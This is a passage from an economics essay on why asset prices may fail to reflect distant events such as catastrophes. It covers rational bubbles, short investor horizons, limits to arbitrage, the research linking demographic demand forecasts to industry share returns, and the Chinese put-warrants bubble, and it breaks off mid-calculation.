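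The real cases Dong and colleagues describe are much milder. In January 2023 the foundation behind the DYDX token postponed the date on which insiders could first transfer their tokens, from February to December, and the price rose when the delay became public. In late November, shortly before the new date, the price fell. Ordinary fear of heavy selling could explain both movements, since nobody expected the market to close. Dong and colleagues also cite a study by Field and Hanka of 1,948 agreements that stop insiders from selling a company's shares for a time after it goes public. When the agreements expired, the shares returned about 1.5% less than expected over three days. The expiry dates are public, so traders who reasoned backwards and faced no obstacles would have lowered the price much earlier.

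### A last date that nobody knows

People can hold an asset even if they are sure that it will eventually collapse. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a 1995 survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, gives the reason, which is that they do not know when the collapse will come. Suppose that a token has a 2% chance of becoming worthless each year and that safe assets earn 3%. If buyers care only about the average result, the price must grow at a rate g in the years when the token survives, where

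0.98 × (1 + g) = 1.03

so g is about 5.1%. The token has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100, and it is certain to fail in the end. Buyers who dislike risk will require a growth rate above 5.1%, because a collapse would cost them their savings.

This makes it harder for a bubble to last. If the economy grows by 4% a year, a token with no risk of collapse can grow by 3% for ever, but one that has to grow by 5.1% will eventually cost more than the young can pay. At these interest and growth rates, a bubble can last only if its chance of collapse is no higher than about 1% a year. Dong and colleagues credit Philippe Weil (1987) with showing that a bubble needs a minimum chance of survival.

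The village with gardens has a minimum too. Let q be the chance that the next generation will still accept the notes. A young person now chooses s to maximise

log(100 − s) + q × log(10 + s) + (1 − q) × log 10

which gives s = (100q − 10) / (1 + q).

| Chance that the notes keep their value for a generation | Highest price that can last |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45 sacks |
| 90% | 42 sacks |
| 50% | 27 sacks |
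| 20% | 8 sacks |
| 10% or less | 0 |

A 2% yearly chance of collapse over a generation of 30 years leaves a 55% chance of survival and a price of 29 sacks.

Uncertainty about when the notes will fail can keep their price above zero only if there is no date by which everyone agrees they will have failed. If it is common knowledge that the notes will be void before 2100, nobody will buy them at the end of 2099, so their price is zero today, as it was after the mayor's announcement. *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints* (2025) similarly puts bubbles on assets whose life will end but has no upper limit in a different class from bubbles on assets with a fixed maximum life.

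### When the holder dies with the asset

In the collapses considered so far, the token's holders survive and would have done better with a safer asset. Extinction makes the safer asset worthless too. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that everyone will die, and the token is otherwise safe. Both assets then pay off only if people survive, so a buyer compares 0.98 × (1 + g) with 0.98 × (1 + r), where g is the token's growth rate and r is the safe rate. The 0.98 cancels, so the token has to grow only as fast as the safe asset.

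| Yearly danger | Safe rate | Growth the token needs while it survives | Extra return over the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 2% chance that the token collapses | 3% | 5.1% | 2.1 points |
| 2% chance that everyone dies, safe rate fixed | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 2% chance that everyone dies, lenders still want 3% on average | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0 |

Extinction risk therefore affects returns only if it changes the safe rate. If that rate depends on something people cannot change, like the return on a grain store, it stays at 3% and people save less. If lenders can demand more, the rate rises, as Chow and colleagues expect. Comparing the return on gold or bitcoin with that on safe bonds may show how likely investors think a collapse in gold or bitcoin is, but it shows nothing about extinction.

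We cannot tell the difference from the price of the village notes either. If 1 − q is the chance that the young die before old age, rather than the chance that the notes fail, the last term in their calculation disappears. That term does not depend on s, so the best choice of s and every price in the table of survival chances stay the same.

### Does the price of gold show that nobody expects the end?

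If everyone knew that the world would end in 2045, nobody would accept a gold coin at the last moment, so nobody would accept one just before that, and so on back to the present, and gold would be worthless today. Gold is expensive, so it may seem that nobody expects the world to end. Faust (1989) considered the monetary version of this problem in *Supernovas in Monetary Theory*, asking whether "the ultimate sunspot" would rule out money.

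The backward reasoning is correct for an asset with no use except resale, whether the last date is a cancellation or extinction. But gold has other uses, such as jewellery and dentistry, and Tirole points out that its value in use sets a minimum for its price. If the world had a known last date, people would still pay for the years in which they could wear the gold. Gold could therefore have a positive price even if everyone agreed on the date. Only a price above the value in use would be evidence against such a date, and that value is hard to measure. Tirole mentions two ways of defining it, which generally give different answers. It could be what users pay for gold now, or what they would pay if investors sold all the gold in their vaults for use.

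Money is useful for making payments and paying taxes. Tirole treats this convenience as income, which gives money a fundamental value, and he proves that money cannot have a bubble if people expect it to remain useful for payments. But its usefulness depends on its future price. A shopkeeper accepts a note because she expects that she can spend it, so a known last date could destroy both the usefulness and the resale value of notes, unless the tax office continued to accept them.

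Bitcoin is a better test than gold because it has no use in jewelry or dentistry, though some people use it for payments. To the extent that its price depends on resale alone, a positive price means that investors cannot all believe the world will end by a particular date, such as 2100, and know that the others believe it too.

It does not rule out much else. Investors might all think there is a 10% chance of extinction within a generation, which lowers the price of the village notes by only 6%, from 45 sacks to 42. To detect such a fall in bitcoin, one would have to know its price without the danger. Investors might also disagree, with some certain that extinction will come in 2035 and others expecting it in 2060 or never. A small group who are sure of the date can sell their coins and spend the money, and the price will depend mainly on everyone else.

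If the danger of extinction is great enough, an asset without income can lose all its value even though nobody knows the date. In the village, this happens when the chance of surviving a generation is 10% or less. In an economy that grows by 4% a year, a 2% yearly chance of extinction is enough if it raises the safe rate to 5.1%, because the bubble then has to grow faster than people's savings. The level of danger that makes the asset worthless varies a lot with how badly people need to save and how much interest rates respond, so the price of bitcoin gives only a loose upper bound on the danger investors see. It is even weaker evidence of what any one owner believes. Someone certain the world will end in 2045 can accept bitcoin in 2026 as long as she expects a shopkeeper to take it in 2027.

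## Fund managers who must sell before the news comes out

A fund manager may know something about a company's distant future but have to sell her shares before the news comes out. She will then profit only if the price has already risen, and it will rise only if other people who know the news have bought in the meantime. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) shows that this can keep news of a distant event out of the price until the event is close, even though every trader in the model behaves rationally and the informed ones are certain of what they know.

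In a simplified example, a manager learns that a company will win a valuable contract some years from now, and that its shares will rise by £10 when the contract is announced. Buying and selling the shares costs her £2. She has to sell before the announcement, and there is an 80% chance that the next manager will also know about the contract and pay a price that reflects it. That manager will have to sell too, with the same 80% chance of finding an informed buyer, and so on until the announcement. If anyone in the chain is uninformed, the price goes back to where it started.

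With one hand-over before the announcement, the news is worth 80% of £10, or £8, to the fund manager. With seven hand-overs, it is worth £2.10, slightly more than the trade costs. With eight, it is worth £1.68, so she doesn't trade, although she knows the shares are too cheap.

The number of owners affects the price a great deal here, unlike in the orchard example, where every villager was sure that the next would know about the last harvest. If each manager keeps the shares for three years, an announcement 19 years away is about six hand-overs away and the news is worth £2.62. If each keeps them for one year, there are 19 hand-overs and the news is worth 14p. The chance that the next manager knows about the announcement matters even more. If that chance were 95% instead of 80%, managers would buy up to 31 hand-overs before the announcement.

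### When an informed trader buys

In Dow and Gorton's overlapping generations model, people live for two periods and can save by buying a bond, which pays fixed interest, or a share, which pays a dividend of either 1 or 0 each period. In any period, one young trader may know for certain what dividend the share will pay on a particular future date. The chance of this is tiny when the date is far away and rises towards 100% as it approaches. An informed trader pays a fixed cost, c, to buy the share and sell it again.

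In half of all periods there are also *hedgers*, young people who buy the share only because it tends to pay out when their wages are low. They know nothing about the dividend. A dealer called a market maker sets the price after seeing the orders, but he cannot tell who placed them or why. The informed trader therefore hides by ordering exactly as many shares as the hedgers would.

If two orders arrive, the market maker knows that one came from an informed trader, and he raises the price at once to reflect the good news. If one order arrives, it could have come from either kind of buyer, and his estimate does not change. If no orders arrive, he lowers the price, because a trader with good news might have bought.

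The informed trader profits when she is the only buyer today, and so pays the old price, and two buyers arrive when she sells. Suppose the dividend on the date will be either £100 or nothing, the market maker still thinks both equally likely, and the trader knows it will be £100. There is a 50% chance that no hedger will buy alongside her. If the next young trader is certain to be informed, there is also a 50% chance that a hedger will buy in the next period, which would reveal the news and raise the price from £50 to £100. The chance of both is a quarter, so her expected gain is a quarter of £50, or £12.50.

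Usually the next trader is not certain to be informed. Let q be the chance that she is. Allowing for the chance that nobody orders and the price falls, the informed trader buys if

12.5 × q / (2 − q) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ > c

where n is the number of periods until the dividend and r is the interest rate. The table takes an interest rate of 3% and assumes that the chance of an informed trader falls by a tenth with each step back from the date.

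| Periods until the dividend | Chance that the next trader is informed | Expected gain if she must sell after one period | Expected gain if she can wait for the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | £9.64 | £23.56 |
| 5 | 66% | £5.26 | £21.57 |
| 10 | 39% | £2.23 | £18.60 |
| 11 | 35% | £1.91 | £18.06 |
| 20 | 14% | £0.50 | £13.84 |
| 40 | 2% | £0.03 | £7.66 |

If trading costs £2, a short-lived informed trader buys when the dividend is ten periods away but not when it is 11 periods away. The market maker knows this, so until the dividend is ten periods away he ignores the orders and keeps the price at the average dividend divided by the interest rate. A trader who could wait for the dividend would buy up to 85 periods ahead. Trading costs therefore keep very distant news out of prices even when traders live long, and they keep out much nearer news when traders' lives are short.

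This fits the evidence on industry shares, whose prices seem not to reflect foreseeable changes in demand more than about five years ahead, though there may be other explanations. Applying the model to catastrophes is harder, because its informed traders act only on good news. A trader who learns of a coming disaster buys nothing, and the market maker sees only that no order arrives. In a real market she could sell short, but she would have to pay to borrow the shares for as long as she waited. If borrowing a share costs 50p a year, a fall of £10 that comes after 20 years earns her nothing. The chain of traders also needs a last one who collects when the event happens, which is impossible if the event is human extinction.

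### Why nobody may study the distant event

Dow and Gorton's traders get their information by chance, whereas managers usually choose what to study. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein examined this choice in a 1992 model. Suppose a share's value depends on two unrelated facts, such as next year's sales and the outcome of a lawsuit that a court will decide in ten years, and each trader has time to study only one. If everyone else studies sales, the price will soon reflect sales, and a trader who studies the lawsuit will have to sell before its outcome affects the price. So she studies sales too. If both facts came out before she had to sell, she would do better to study the one the others had neglected.

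Long-term investors do not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Only the Market Can Vindicate You* (Jann, 2015), some traders know what a share is worth but must sell before everyone else finds out. They sell to long-term investors, who can wait but have no information of their own and have to guess the share's value from price movements.

Two outcomes are possible. If the investors take a rising price as a sign of good news, the informed traders buy, the investors raise their estimate, and the traders sell to them at a profit. If the investors think price movements carry no information, the informed traders have no reason to trade on what they know, so price movements carry none. The market can stay in the second state for a long time, and can leave it suddenly when the informed traders learn enough about each other to act together. Jann adds that a manager has the same incentives without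 a forced sale if her employer values her holdings at market prices every few months.

### Other people's moods

A trader who values a share correctly can still lose money if others misprice it even more before she sells. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) studied this risk in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, using two assets that pay the same certain dividend for ever. Anyone can exchange the first for £1 at any time. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price can change. Someone who never had to sell would pay £1 for either.

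Investors in the model live for two periods, however, and must sell the second asset to the next generation. Some of that generation will be *noise traders*, who act on worthless signals as if they were information, and nobody knows how cheerful or gloomy they will be. Sensible investors dislike risk, so they do not buy enough to bring the price back to £1. If noise traders are too gloomy as often as they are too cheerful, the average price is

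1 − 2kμ²σ² / (r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the share of noise traders among investors, σ measures how widely their mistakes about the next price vary, k measures how much investors dislike risk, and r is the dividend, which is also the interest rate.

Suppose half of all investors are noise traders, their mistakes are typically about 10p in either direction, r is 5% and k is 1. The asset then sells for 91p on average and typically moves about 5p either way. A buyer who could hold it for ever would earn 5.5% instead of 5% without risk. People who must sell after one period forgo that extra return because the price might fall before they sell.

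Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama had argued that better-informed traders correct such prices, and that people who trade on mistaken beliefs, known as noise traders, lose their money and drop out. De Long and colleagues found that noise traders can instead earn more than sensible investors. Their unpredictability pushes down an asset's price, and if they are optimistic on average, they hold more of that asset. This happens only if their mood affects the whole market. When mistakes about individual shares are unrelated, sensible investors can correct the prices by spreading their money across many shares. A general reluctance to think about a distant catastrophe should therefore distort prices for longer than a mistake about one company.

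### Clients who take their money back

Professional traders mostly use other people's money, which gives them another reason to sell early. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, modelled a fund manager who knows for certain what a share is worth. Her clients cannot tell whether she is skilful or a gambler, so they judge her by the price. Their money shrinks according to the rule

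F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − P₂ / P₁)

where F₁ and F₂ are the size of the fund at the first and second dates, D₁ is the amount she put into the share, P₁ and P₂ are its prices, and a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the fund loses only what the share has lost. If a is larger, clients also withdraw money.

Suppose a share is worth £100 and sells for £80, and the manager spends her whole fund of £100 million on 1.25 million shares. Uninformed traders then push the price down to £60, so her shares are worth £75 million. If a is 2, she has £50 million left under the formula, so she has to sell £25 million of shares to pay her clients. She still holds about 833,000 shares when the price recovers to £100.

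If she had invested only half the fund, her clients would have withdrawn £12.5 million, which she could have paid in cash. She could then have spent the remaining £37.5 million on shares at £60, bringing her holding to 1.25 million shares before the recovery. A manager is most likely to have to sell when the share is most underpriced. If she expects this, she holds money back at the start, so the price stays further from £100 than her knowledge would justify.

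The clients in this model are sensible, but they cannot tell whether a price is falling because of random selling or because the manager was wrong. The danger is greatest in trades that take a long time to pay off, so managers prefer to exploit mispricing that the market will soon correct. Mispricing of distant income can therefore persist even if managers know about it.

### Why expectations do not fold back

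In the model of Allen and colleagues, traders each combine a public clue with a private one and do not have to wait for one informed buyer. What a single person expects today to believe tomorrow is the same as what she believes today, because if she expected to change her mind in a known direction, she would already have changed it. Averages of different people's expectations do not have this property, because each person has to guess the others' private clues.

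Suppose a public report suggests that a share will pay £100, but it will actually pay £60. Traders' private clues average £60 and are as reliable as the report, so the average trader expects £80. If traders learn nothing from prices, the price at the last sale will be £80. The people who buy one sale earlier have to predict that price, so they give the public report more weight and pay £90. The price is £95 one sale before that, and £97.50 at the sale before that.

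The price therefore starts too close to the report and drifts slowly towards the truth. At every date except the last, it is further from the truth than the average opinion is. When traders can also learn from past prices, the price lies between these figures and the average opinion. If traders are more willing to take risks, they place larger orders, and others can learn more from the price about what they know.

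Allen and colleagues compared short-lived traders with traders who live until the payout. In a version with two sales and very noisy prices, the average price is £80 at both dates if traders are long-lived, but £90 at the first date if they are short-lived. Allen and colleagues point out that the effect appears even if only some traders have to spend their money early. They also cite simulations by Bacchetta and van Wincoop suggesting that the difference between the two kinds of trader may not be very large.

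This mechanism gives too much weight to public information, so it can make prices too low as well as too high when a danger is distant. If official forecasts are alarming and people's private information is reassuring, short-lived traders will make the price too low.

### What changes when investors have longer

In *Investment Horizons and Asset Prices under Asymmetric Information*, Albagli (2012) varied how many periods investors live. Some of his investors know the underlying state of a company's dividends, and the rest try to infer it from dividends and prices. The oldest investors must sell everything before they die.

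When investors live longer, a smaller share of them have to sell in each period. If everyone lives for two periods, half of all investors sell everything to the other half in each period, compared with one in 30 if everyone lives for 30 periods. Longer lives also make each investor more willing to take risks, because she can spread a loss over more periods. An investor in her last period who loses £100 has to consume £100 less immediately, while one who lives for ever and earns 5% can consume about £4.76 less in each period.

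In Albagli's model, when investors live longer, prices swing less and informed investors trade more boldly. Even if only a few people are informed, the price behaves almost as if everyone were. When lives are short, informed investors are cautious, so others learn little from the price. The uninformed become less willing to buy, the price swings more, and the informed become more cautious still. This is the stable one of the model's two possible outcomes. In the other, longer lives make prices more volatile, but that outcome disappears when investors live forever. Albagli's informed investors know about current dividends, not an event decades away, so his model supports the case for longer horizons but doesn't show how far ahead prices would reflect events.

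Some researchers think short horizons do less harm. In a model by Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, described in IESE Insight, whether short-term trading makes prices less informative depends on how long large banks and institutions that trade for other reasons keep their positions. Banning short-term investment may also be a poor remedy. In a model by Crouzet, Dew-Becker and Nathanson (2019), *On the Effects of Restricting Short-Term Investment*, a tax or ban does not reduce the information in prices about the distant future, but it lowers profits for both long-term and short-term investors.

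### How far ahead real managers look

The American funds studied by Ma and colleagues measured performance over three years on average, but a manager's horizon can be shorter if clients can leave at any time, as they can in most mutual funds. It can also be shorter than the time she plans to hold a share. She may intend to keep it for ten years but sell in the third because her employer has lost patience.

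Huang and You (2026) suggest that artificial intelligence will shorten horizons further. They hypothesize that mutual funds using AI tools pay more attention to signals about the near future and less to a company's long-term prospects, partly because the tools work better at some horizons than others.

Even investors who can wait may prefer quick trades if they have little money to invest. Dow, Han and Sangiorgi (2024), in *The short-termism trap*, explain that holding one position for years prevents an investor from using the same money elsewhere. Suppose one trade will earn £20 on £100 when a danger becomes obvious in 19 years, and another will earn £2 on the same £100 in three months. The first earns about 1% a year, and the second earns about 8% a year if the investor can keep finding trades like it. Even an immortal investor with only £100 would then choose the second.

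Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave the best-known policy version of this worry in a speech to insurers in September 2015. He called climate change a "tragedy of the horizon" because its worst effects will come after the periods that businesses, politicians and central banks plan for, so they have little direct reason to prevent those effects. He wanted companies to publish more about their climate risks.

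Dow and Gorton's model shows why making a danger public could help. Each manager can then be more confident that the next will know about it. In the simplified illustration, increasing that confidence from 80% to 95% raises the limit from seven hand-overs to 31. But the next manager must also believe the published figures, or expect her own successor to. Allen and colleagues' work suggests another risk, that short-lived traders will give the published figures too much weight if those figures are wrong.

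### Pension funds, endowments and sovereign funds

One reply to Carney is that some large investors have very long horizons. A pension fund may have to pay today's 30-year-old members in the 2060s, a university endowment is meant to last indefinitely, and sovereign funds invest a state's savings for future citizens. If these investors see that a price ignores a distant danger, they can act on it even if no buyer will soon agree with them.

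Long-lived funds' effect on prices depends partly on their size. Norway's sovereign fund, one of the largest, owns about 1.5% of all listed shares. If it feared an event in 2045, it could sell its shares, but less worried investors could buy them, perhaps at only a slightly lower price. To push the price down further, the fund would have to sell short on a scale few such institutions would accept. Together, such funds own far more shares, but they would have to agree about the danger to have a larger effect.

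Dow and colleagues find a threshold in a related problem, how companies choose between short and long projects. In their model, companies choose short projects because traders with short horizons study these more closely, which makes share prices more informative. If enough investors never have to sell early, some companies switch to long projects and attract them. Below a critical number, these long-term investors make no difference. The result does not prove that there is a similar threshold for pricing a distant catastrophe.

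Institutions with long horizons also often hire outside managers. In a 1999 model by Alexander Gümbel, clients want to know quickly whether a manager is any good, so that they can replace a bad one. They therefore prefer her to look for information about the near future, because they can soon see whether she was right. A pension fund's trustees could reasonably do the same, even though their members will not retire for 30 years. If the trustees asked a manager to bet on an event in 2045, they might have to wait until the 2040s to find out whether she had any skill.

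A fund that manages its own money can avoid some of this if its board will accept many years of poor results. It also needs to understand the danger, because in Jann's model prices can still fail to reflect the news even though long-term investors are as patient as they need to be.

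## Industry shares and demand that birth records foretold

When American births rise, the number of ten-year-olds rises ten years later, and parents buy more bicycles. Birth records are public, so investors can foresee this demand years ahead. But if investors look only a few years ahead, shares in bicycle makers will not respond until the children are nearly old enough to ride. DellaVigna and Pollet's *Demographics and Industry Returns* (2007) uses predictable changes in demand like this one to measure how far ahead share prices reflect the future, with data on 48 American industries from 1939 to 2003.

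### From births to demand

They first forecast how many people of each age there would be in later years. Each year's forecast started from the number of people of every age that year. They applied the latest birth and death rates and adjusted for migration, using only figures that investors could have had at the time. The forecasts explained 84% of the variation in how fast age groups grew over the next five years, and 70% over the five years after that. For children and teenagers, the figure for the later period was only 42%, because many of them had not been born when the forecasts were made.

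Next they used household surveys from 1935–36, 1960–61, 1972–73 and 1983–84 to find out what people buy at each age. Spending on bicycles peaks when the head of the household is between 35 and 45 and probably has children of the right age. Spending on medicines rises with age, and spending on beer and wine peaks about 20 years earlier in life than spending on spirits. These patterns changed little between surveys. A forecaster in 1965 could therefore predict toy demand in 1975 by multiplying the expected number of people of each age by the average amount people of that age spent on toys in 1960–61, and adding up the results. The same method, applied in 1975, predicted that demand for school textbooks would fall and then recover, while demand for college textbooks would rise and then fall as the baby boomers passed through college.

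Age makes little difference to spending on food or oil, so DellaVigna and Pollet focused on the 20 industries each year whose forecast growth varied most. Toy makers, brewers and nursing homes were among them in most years, and life insurers in about a third of years. The main results cover 1974 to 2003, when more of these industries had listed companies and the data were better.

Extra customers raise share prices only if they raise profits, and in a business that anyone can enter, new competitors would take the gain. But an additional percentage point of yearly demand growth went with a rise in return on equity (profit as a share of the shareholders' money in the business) from about 11% to about 14%.

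### When the school-bus shares should rise

DellaVigna and Pollet explain the test with a company that makes school buses. Unusually many babies are born in 2004 and start school in 2010, when the company sells more buses.

Suppose a company's shares are worth £100 and pay £5 a year, investors require a 5% return, and extra births will add £5 a share to the dividend each year from 2010 to 2015. Investors who look all the way ahead will raise the price to about £120 in 2004. Those who look only five years ahead will not price in the extra 2010 dividend until 2005, the extra 2011 dividend until 2006, and so on.

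| End of year | Price if investors look all the way ahead | Return that year | Price if they look five years ahead | Return that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £120 | 25% | £100 | 5% |
| 2005 | £121 | 5% | £104 | 9% |
| 2007 | £123 | 5% | £112 | 9% |
| 2009 | £125 | 5% | £122 | 8% |
| 2010 | £122 | 5% | £122 | 8% |
| 2011 | £118 | 5% | £118 | 5% |

In the first case, someone who reads the 2004 birth records a year later gains nothing from them, because the price already includes the news. In the second, she can earn 8% or 9% a year for six years from information that was public at the start. If old public news predicts high returns, it must have entered the price late. Investors might instead overreact to the births and push the price too high in 2004, and the same news would then predict low returns.

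### What the shares did

After adjusting for market-wide movements, DellaVigna and Pollet found that each additional percentage point of annual demand growth forecast for five to ten years ahead was associated with a return 5 to 10 percentage points higher over the next year. Demand growth forecast for the next five years had no reliable effect. When they tested each future year separately, demand four to eight years ahead predicted returns, and the effect was strongest at seven years. Investors seem to have already priced in nearer demand but not yet noticed demand further away.

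A full-point difference in growth is nearly twice the typical variation, so for most industries the effect was smaller than these figures suggest. The estimates are also imprecise. The main one is 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. It falls to 6.9 when only industries in the same year are compared, and is between 5 and 6 over the longer period from 1939. Both lower estimates are on the edge of statistical significance.

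DellaVigna and Pollet also calculated the return from buying shares each year in the industries with the best long-term demand forecasts and selling short those with the worst. From 1974 to 2003 this strategy earned between 6% and 7% a year after adjusting for risk. It earned 8.2% in industries dominated by a few companies and 3% in less concentrated ones. Over the whole period from 1939 it earned 4%. The 3% and 4% returns could be due to chance. Most of the profit came from the shares bought, not those sold short.

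### Why the news came late

DellaVigna and Pollet think investors do not look far enough ahead. In their model, investors forecast profits correctly for the next *h* years. For later years, they combine a long-run average with an extension of the trend over the last few of those *h* years. Each year, one more future year falls within the *h*-year horizon, and the price responds.

The extension matters for the size of the effect. If investors learned about one good year and carried nothing forward, the share price would rise by slightly less than that year's extra profit. In fact, demand had about 3.3 times as much effect on returns as on profitability. In the model this ratio is

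ρʰ × [1 + (1 − w) × ρ / ((1 − ρ) × n)]

where ρ is the value today of £1 due next year, w is the weight investors give to the long-run average, and n is the number of visible years from which they extrapolate. With ρ at 0.96, h at five years, w at one half and n at four, the ratio is 0.815 × 4, or about 3.3. DellaVigna and Pollet chose these values to show that the model can fit the data, so the match is not separate evidence for it.

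Professional analysts' forecasts support a limit of about five years. In 1990, a large database of them covered 4,144 companies. Analysts had forecast earnings two years ahead for 96% of the companies, three years ahead for 47%, and five years ahead for fewer than 10%. The database contained no forecasts beyond five years.

The high returns could instead be a reward for some risk that DellaVigna and Pollet failed to measure. They could not exclude this, but it is hard to explain why such a risk would accompany strong demand five to ten years away and not strong demand next year. Investors might also have foreseen the demand but wrongly expected new competitors to take the profits. They would then have been surprised when the profits arrived, and near-term demand would have predicted returns, which it did not. The same objection applies to the idea that people overlook slow changes until companies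 report their earnings.

DellaVigna and Pollet also doubted that fund managers' short horizons were to blame, because the strategy earned high returns over single years. But the margin of error on its monthly return implies that its yearly return typically varied by about 15 percentage points, so it would have lost money in roughly one year in three. A manager with impatient clients could have known about the birth records and still not traded on them.

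### Managers who seem to have known

If investors overlook distant demand, shares in a toy company with good prospects seven years from now are too cheap, and the company's managers should avoid selling new ones. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Capital Budgeting vs. Market Timing*, tested this on the same industries from 1974 to 2004. They assumed that managers see further ahead than investors because managers have to plan for the long term.

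When an industry's demand was forecast to grow one percentage point a year faster over the next five years, its share of newly listed companies was about 2.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.3%. This is what one would expect if companies raise money to expand. But the same extra growth five to ten years ahead went with a share about 3 points lower, and companies already on the stock market also sold fewer new shares when their distant prospects were good. This second pattern is hard to explain by a need for money, since companies with good prospects should want more of it. Managers holding back shares to signal their confidence could explain it, but DellaVigna and Pollet point out that publishing the birth figures would be a cheaper signal.

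The study suggests that some people used the information before the market did. It isn't an independent check on the earlier result, though, because it covers nearly the same companies and years.

### Does it still work?

Ammann, Berchtold and Seiz (2008), in *Do Demographic Changes Affect Pharmaceutical Companies' Returns?*, repeated the test on 61 drug companies from 1986 to 2006, using survey data on which age groups take which medicines. Demand growth five to ten years ahead again predicted returns and growth in the nearer term did not, but each additional point of growth predicted only 2 to 3 more points of return. Most of these years overlap with the original sample, so the study extends the result to different companies more than to a different period.

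Neither study shows whether the gap survived once traders could read about it. A 2026 Goldman Sachs report, as summarised by the Australian stockbroker Morgans, hints that it may not have closed completely. Among about 3,000 companies worldwide, those whose customer numbers were growing because of population change had larger revenue surprises and fewer earnings disappointments over the previous three years. But these surprises mean that analysts underestimated near-term revenue, and the summary does not include whether the shares earned more.

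### The slump that baby boomers were supposed to cause

Economists also used birth records to make a bolder forecast, about the prices of houses and shares. The baby boomers, born in the two decades after the Second World War, would have to sell to a smaller generation. If resale value depends on the number of younger buyers, as in the model of Geanakoplos and colleagues, prices should fall when the boomers sell.

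Mankiw and Weil (1989), in *The Baby Boom, the Baby Bust, and the Housing Market*, argued that boomers reaching house-buying age were the major cause of the rise in American house prices in the 1970s. They expected housing demand to grow more slowly in the 1990s than at any time in the previous 40 years, and forecast that real house prices would fall by 47% between 1987 and 2007 if the old relation between demand and prices continued. Real prices instead rose by about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2004, according to *Housing markets and demographics*, a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. That is a total rise of about 80%, whereas the forecast implied a fall of about 40% by 2004.

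The forecast assumed that buyers would not look ahead. The size of the baby boom was known by the mid-1960s, so far-sighted buyers would have bid up house prices then, not when the boomers needed homes. The forecast's equation also fitted only the 1950s and 1960s, as *Are Real House Prices Likely to Decline by 47 Percent?* pointed out, and its prediction for 1970 to 1987 was wrong by a factor of four. That paper's own best guess, a fall of 10% to 15%, was wrong too. Woodward (1991), in *Economists' prejudices*, objected that housing supply is fairly flexible in the long run, so when fewer people want houses, builders put up fewer and prices need not fall as far.

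People between 40 and 60 do most of the saving in the United States, and Ang and Maddaloni noted in *Do Demographic Changes Affect Risk Premiums?* (2005) that this group would grow until about 2010 and then shrink. Several economists had attributed part of the rise in share prices in the 1990s to the baby boomers, and Andrew Abel argued that prices would fall when the boomers retired. James Poterba was sceptical because retired people spend their savings only gradually.

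Arnott and Chaves (2012), of the investment firm Research Affiliates, used population figures to forecast yearly share returns for 2011 to 2020. They predicted 0% to 4% in the United States, less than −2% in Japan and more than 9% in China. None of these forecasts came true, as the investment newsletter Firstlinks later pointed out. By June 2026, when most boomers had turned 65, American shares were near record highs after double-digit gains in each of the previous three years, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs doubles down on stock market outlook for 2026* (2026).

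These failures do not show that owners can ignore younger buyers. A seller depends on how much money buyers have and what else they could do with it, and the size of the next generation is only a small part of that. Incomes, interest rates and foreign buyers also matter, and together they outweighed the effect of the boomers. The period includes only one such generation, so the evidence cannot rule out a modest effect hidden by other changes.

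### What a slow signal implies for a rare event

If investors applied the five-year limit to a catastrophe, prices would fall very late. The shares in the orchard section should lose 6.9% of their value as soon as people learn of a 10% chance that all dividends will stop after 20 years. Investors who look only five years ahead would pay the full price for another 15 years. The price would then fall by 9.1%, and anyone who had already sold would avoid the loss.

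Investors may not treat a catastrophe in this way. The number of eight-year-olds changes slowly and rarely makes the news, while a warning that the world may end attracts attention however distant the date. But investors had decades of experience with births and toys, and they still seem to have reacted late. There are no spending surveys or past cases for estimating the effect of an event that has never happened, so even attentive investors would disagree about how likely it is, and some might reasonably give it little weight. Buyers who did not act on the forecast of a 47% fall in house prices did well, and an observer in 1990 could not have told from prices alone whether they had overlooked the forecast or considered it and disagreed.

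The industry results also concern differences between shares. DellaVigna and Pollet wanted to know whether toy makers did better than other companies, so they removed the movement of the whole market before looking for a pattern. If investors neglected a danger to every company, all share prices would be too high, and this method would not detect the overpricing.

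## Chinese warrants and laboratory shares with a known last day

Between 2005 and 2008, people in China traded *put warrants* that were almost certain to expire worthless on a known date. A put warrant gives its holder the right to sell a share back to the company that issued it at a fixed price, the *strike price*, during a set period. If the strike price is 8 yuan and the share trades at 5 yuan, the right is worth 3 yuan. If the share trades at 26 yuan, the right is worth nothing, because the holder could sell the share for more in the market.

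Investors had much less room to disagree about the warrants than about toy sales several years ahead, because the warrants' value depended on a share price that every trader could see. In the last weeks, that price often meant the warrants had no chance of paying anything.

### How much a warrant could be worth

Xiong and Yu (2009), in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, studied all 16 put warrants that expired before May 2008. Companies had issued them as part of the compensation to investors for a reform that put large state shareholdings on the market, which investors feared would push share prices down. Instead, the Shanghai share index rose from 1,080 in June 2005 to 6,124 in October 2007. When each warrant expired, its underlying share was trading above the strike price.

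In April 2006 the liquor producer WuLiangYe issued a warrant giving holders the right to sell its shares at 7.96 yuan, when the shares cost 7.11 yuan. By October 2007 the shares had reached 71.56 yuan. A right to sell becomes less valuable as the share price rises, but the warrant's price also rose, from 0.99 yuan to 8.15 yuan in June 2007.

Xiong and Yu first valued the warrants with the Black-Scholes model, a standard formula that uses the share price, how much it varies and the time left until expiry. They treated any value below 0.0005 yuan as zero. Each warrant had a model value of zero for between 6 and 165 trading days, 54 on average. During those days the warrants sold for an average of 1.00 yuan.

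The formula rests on assumptions that may not have suited China, so Xiong and Yu also used a ceiling that needs no model. Chinese exchanges did not let a share fall by more than 10% in a day. On 7 March 2008, WuLiangYe's shares closed at 50.61 yuan, with 18 trading days left until the warrant expired. Even if they had fallen by the maximum every day, they would have ended at

50.61 × 0.9¹⁸ = 7.60 yuan

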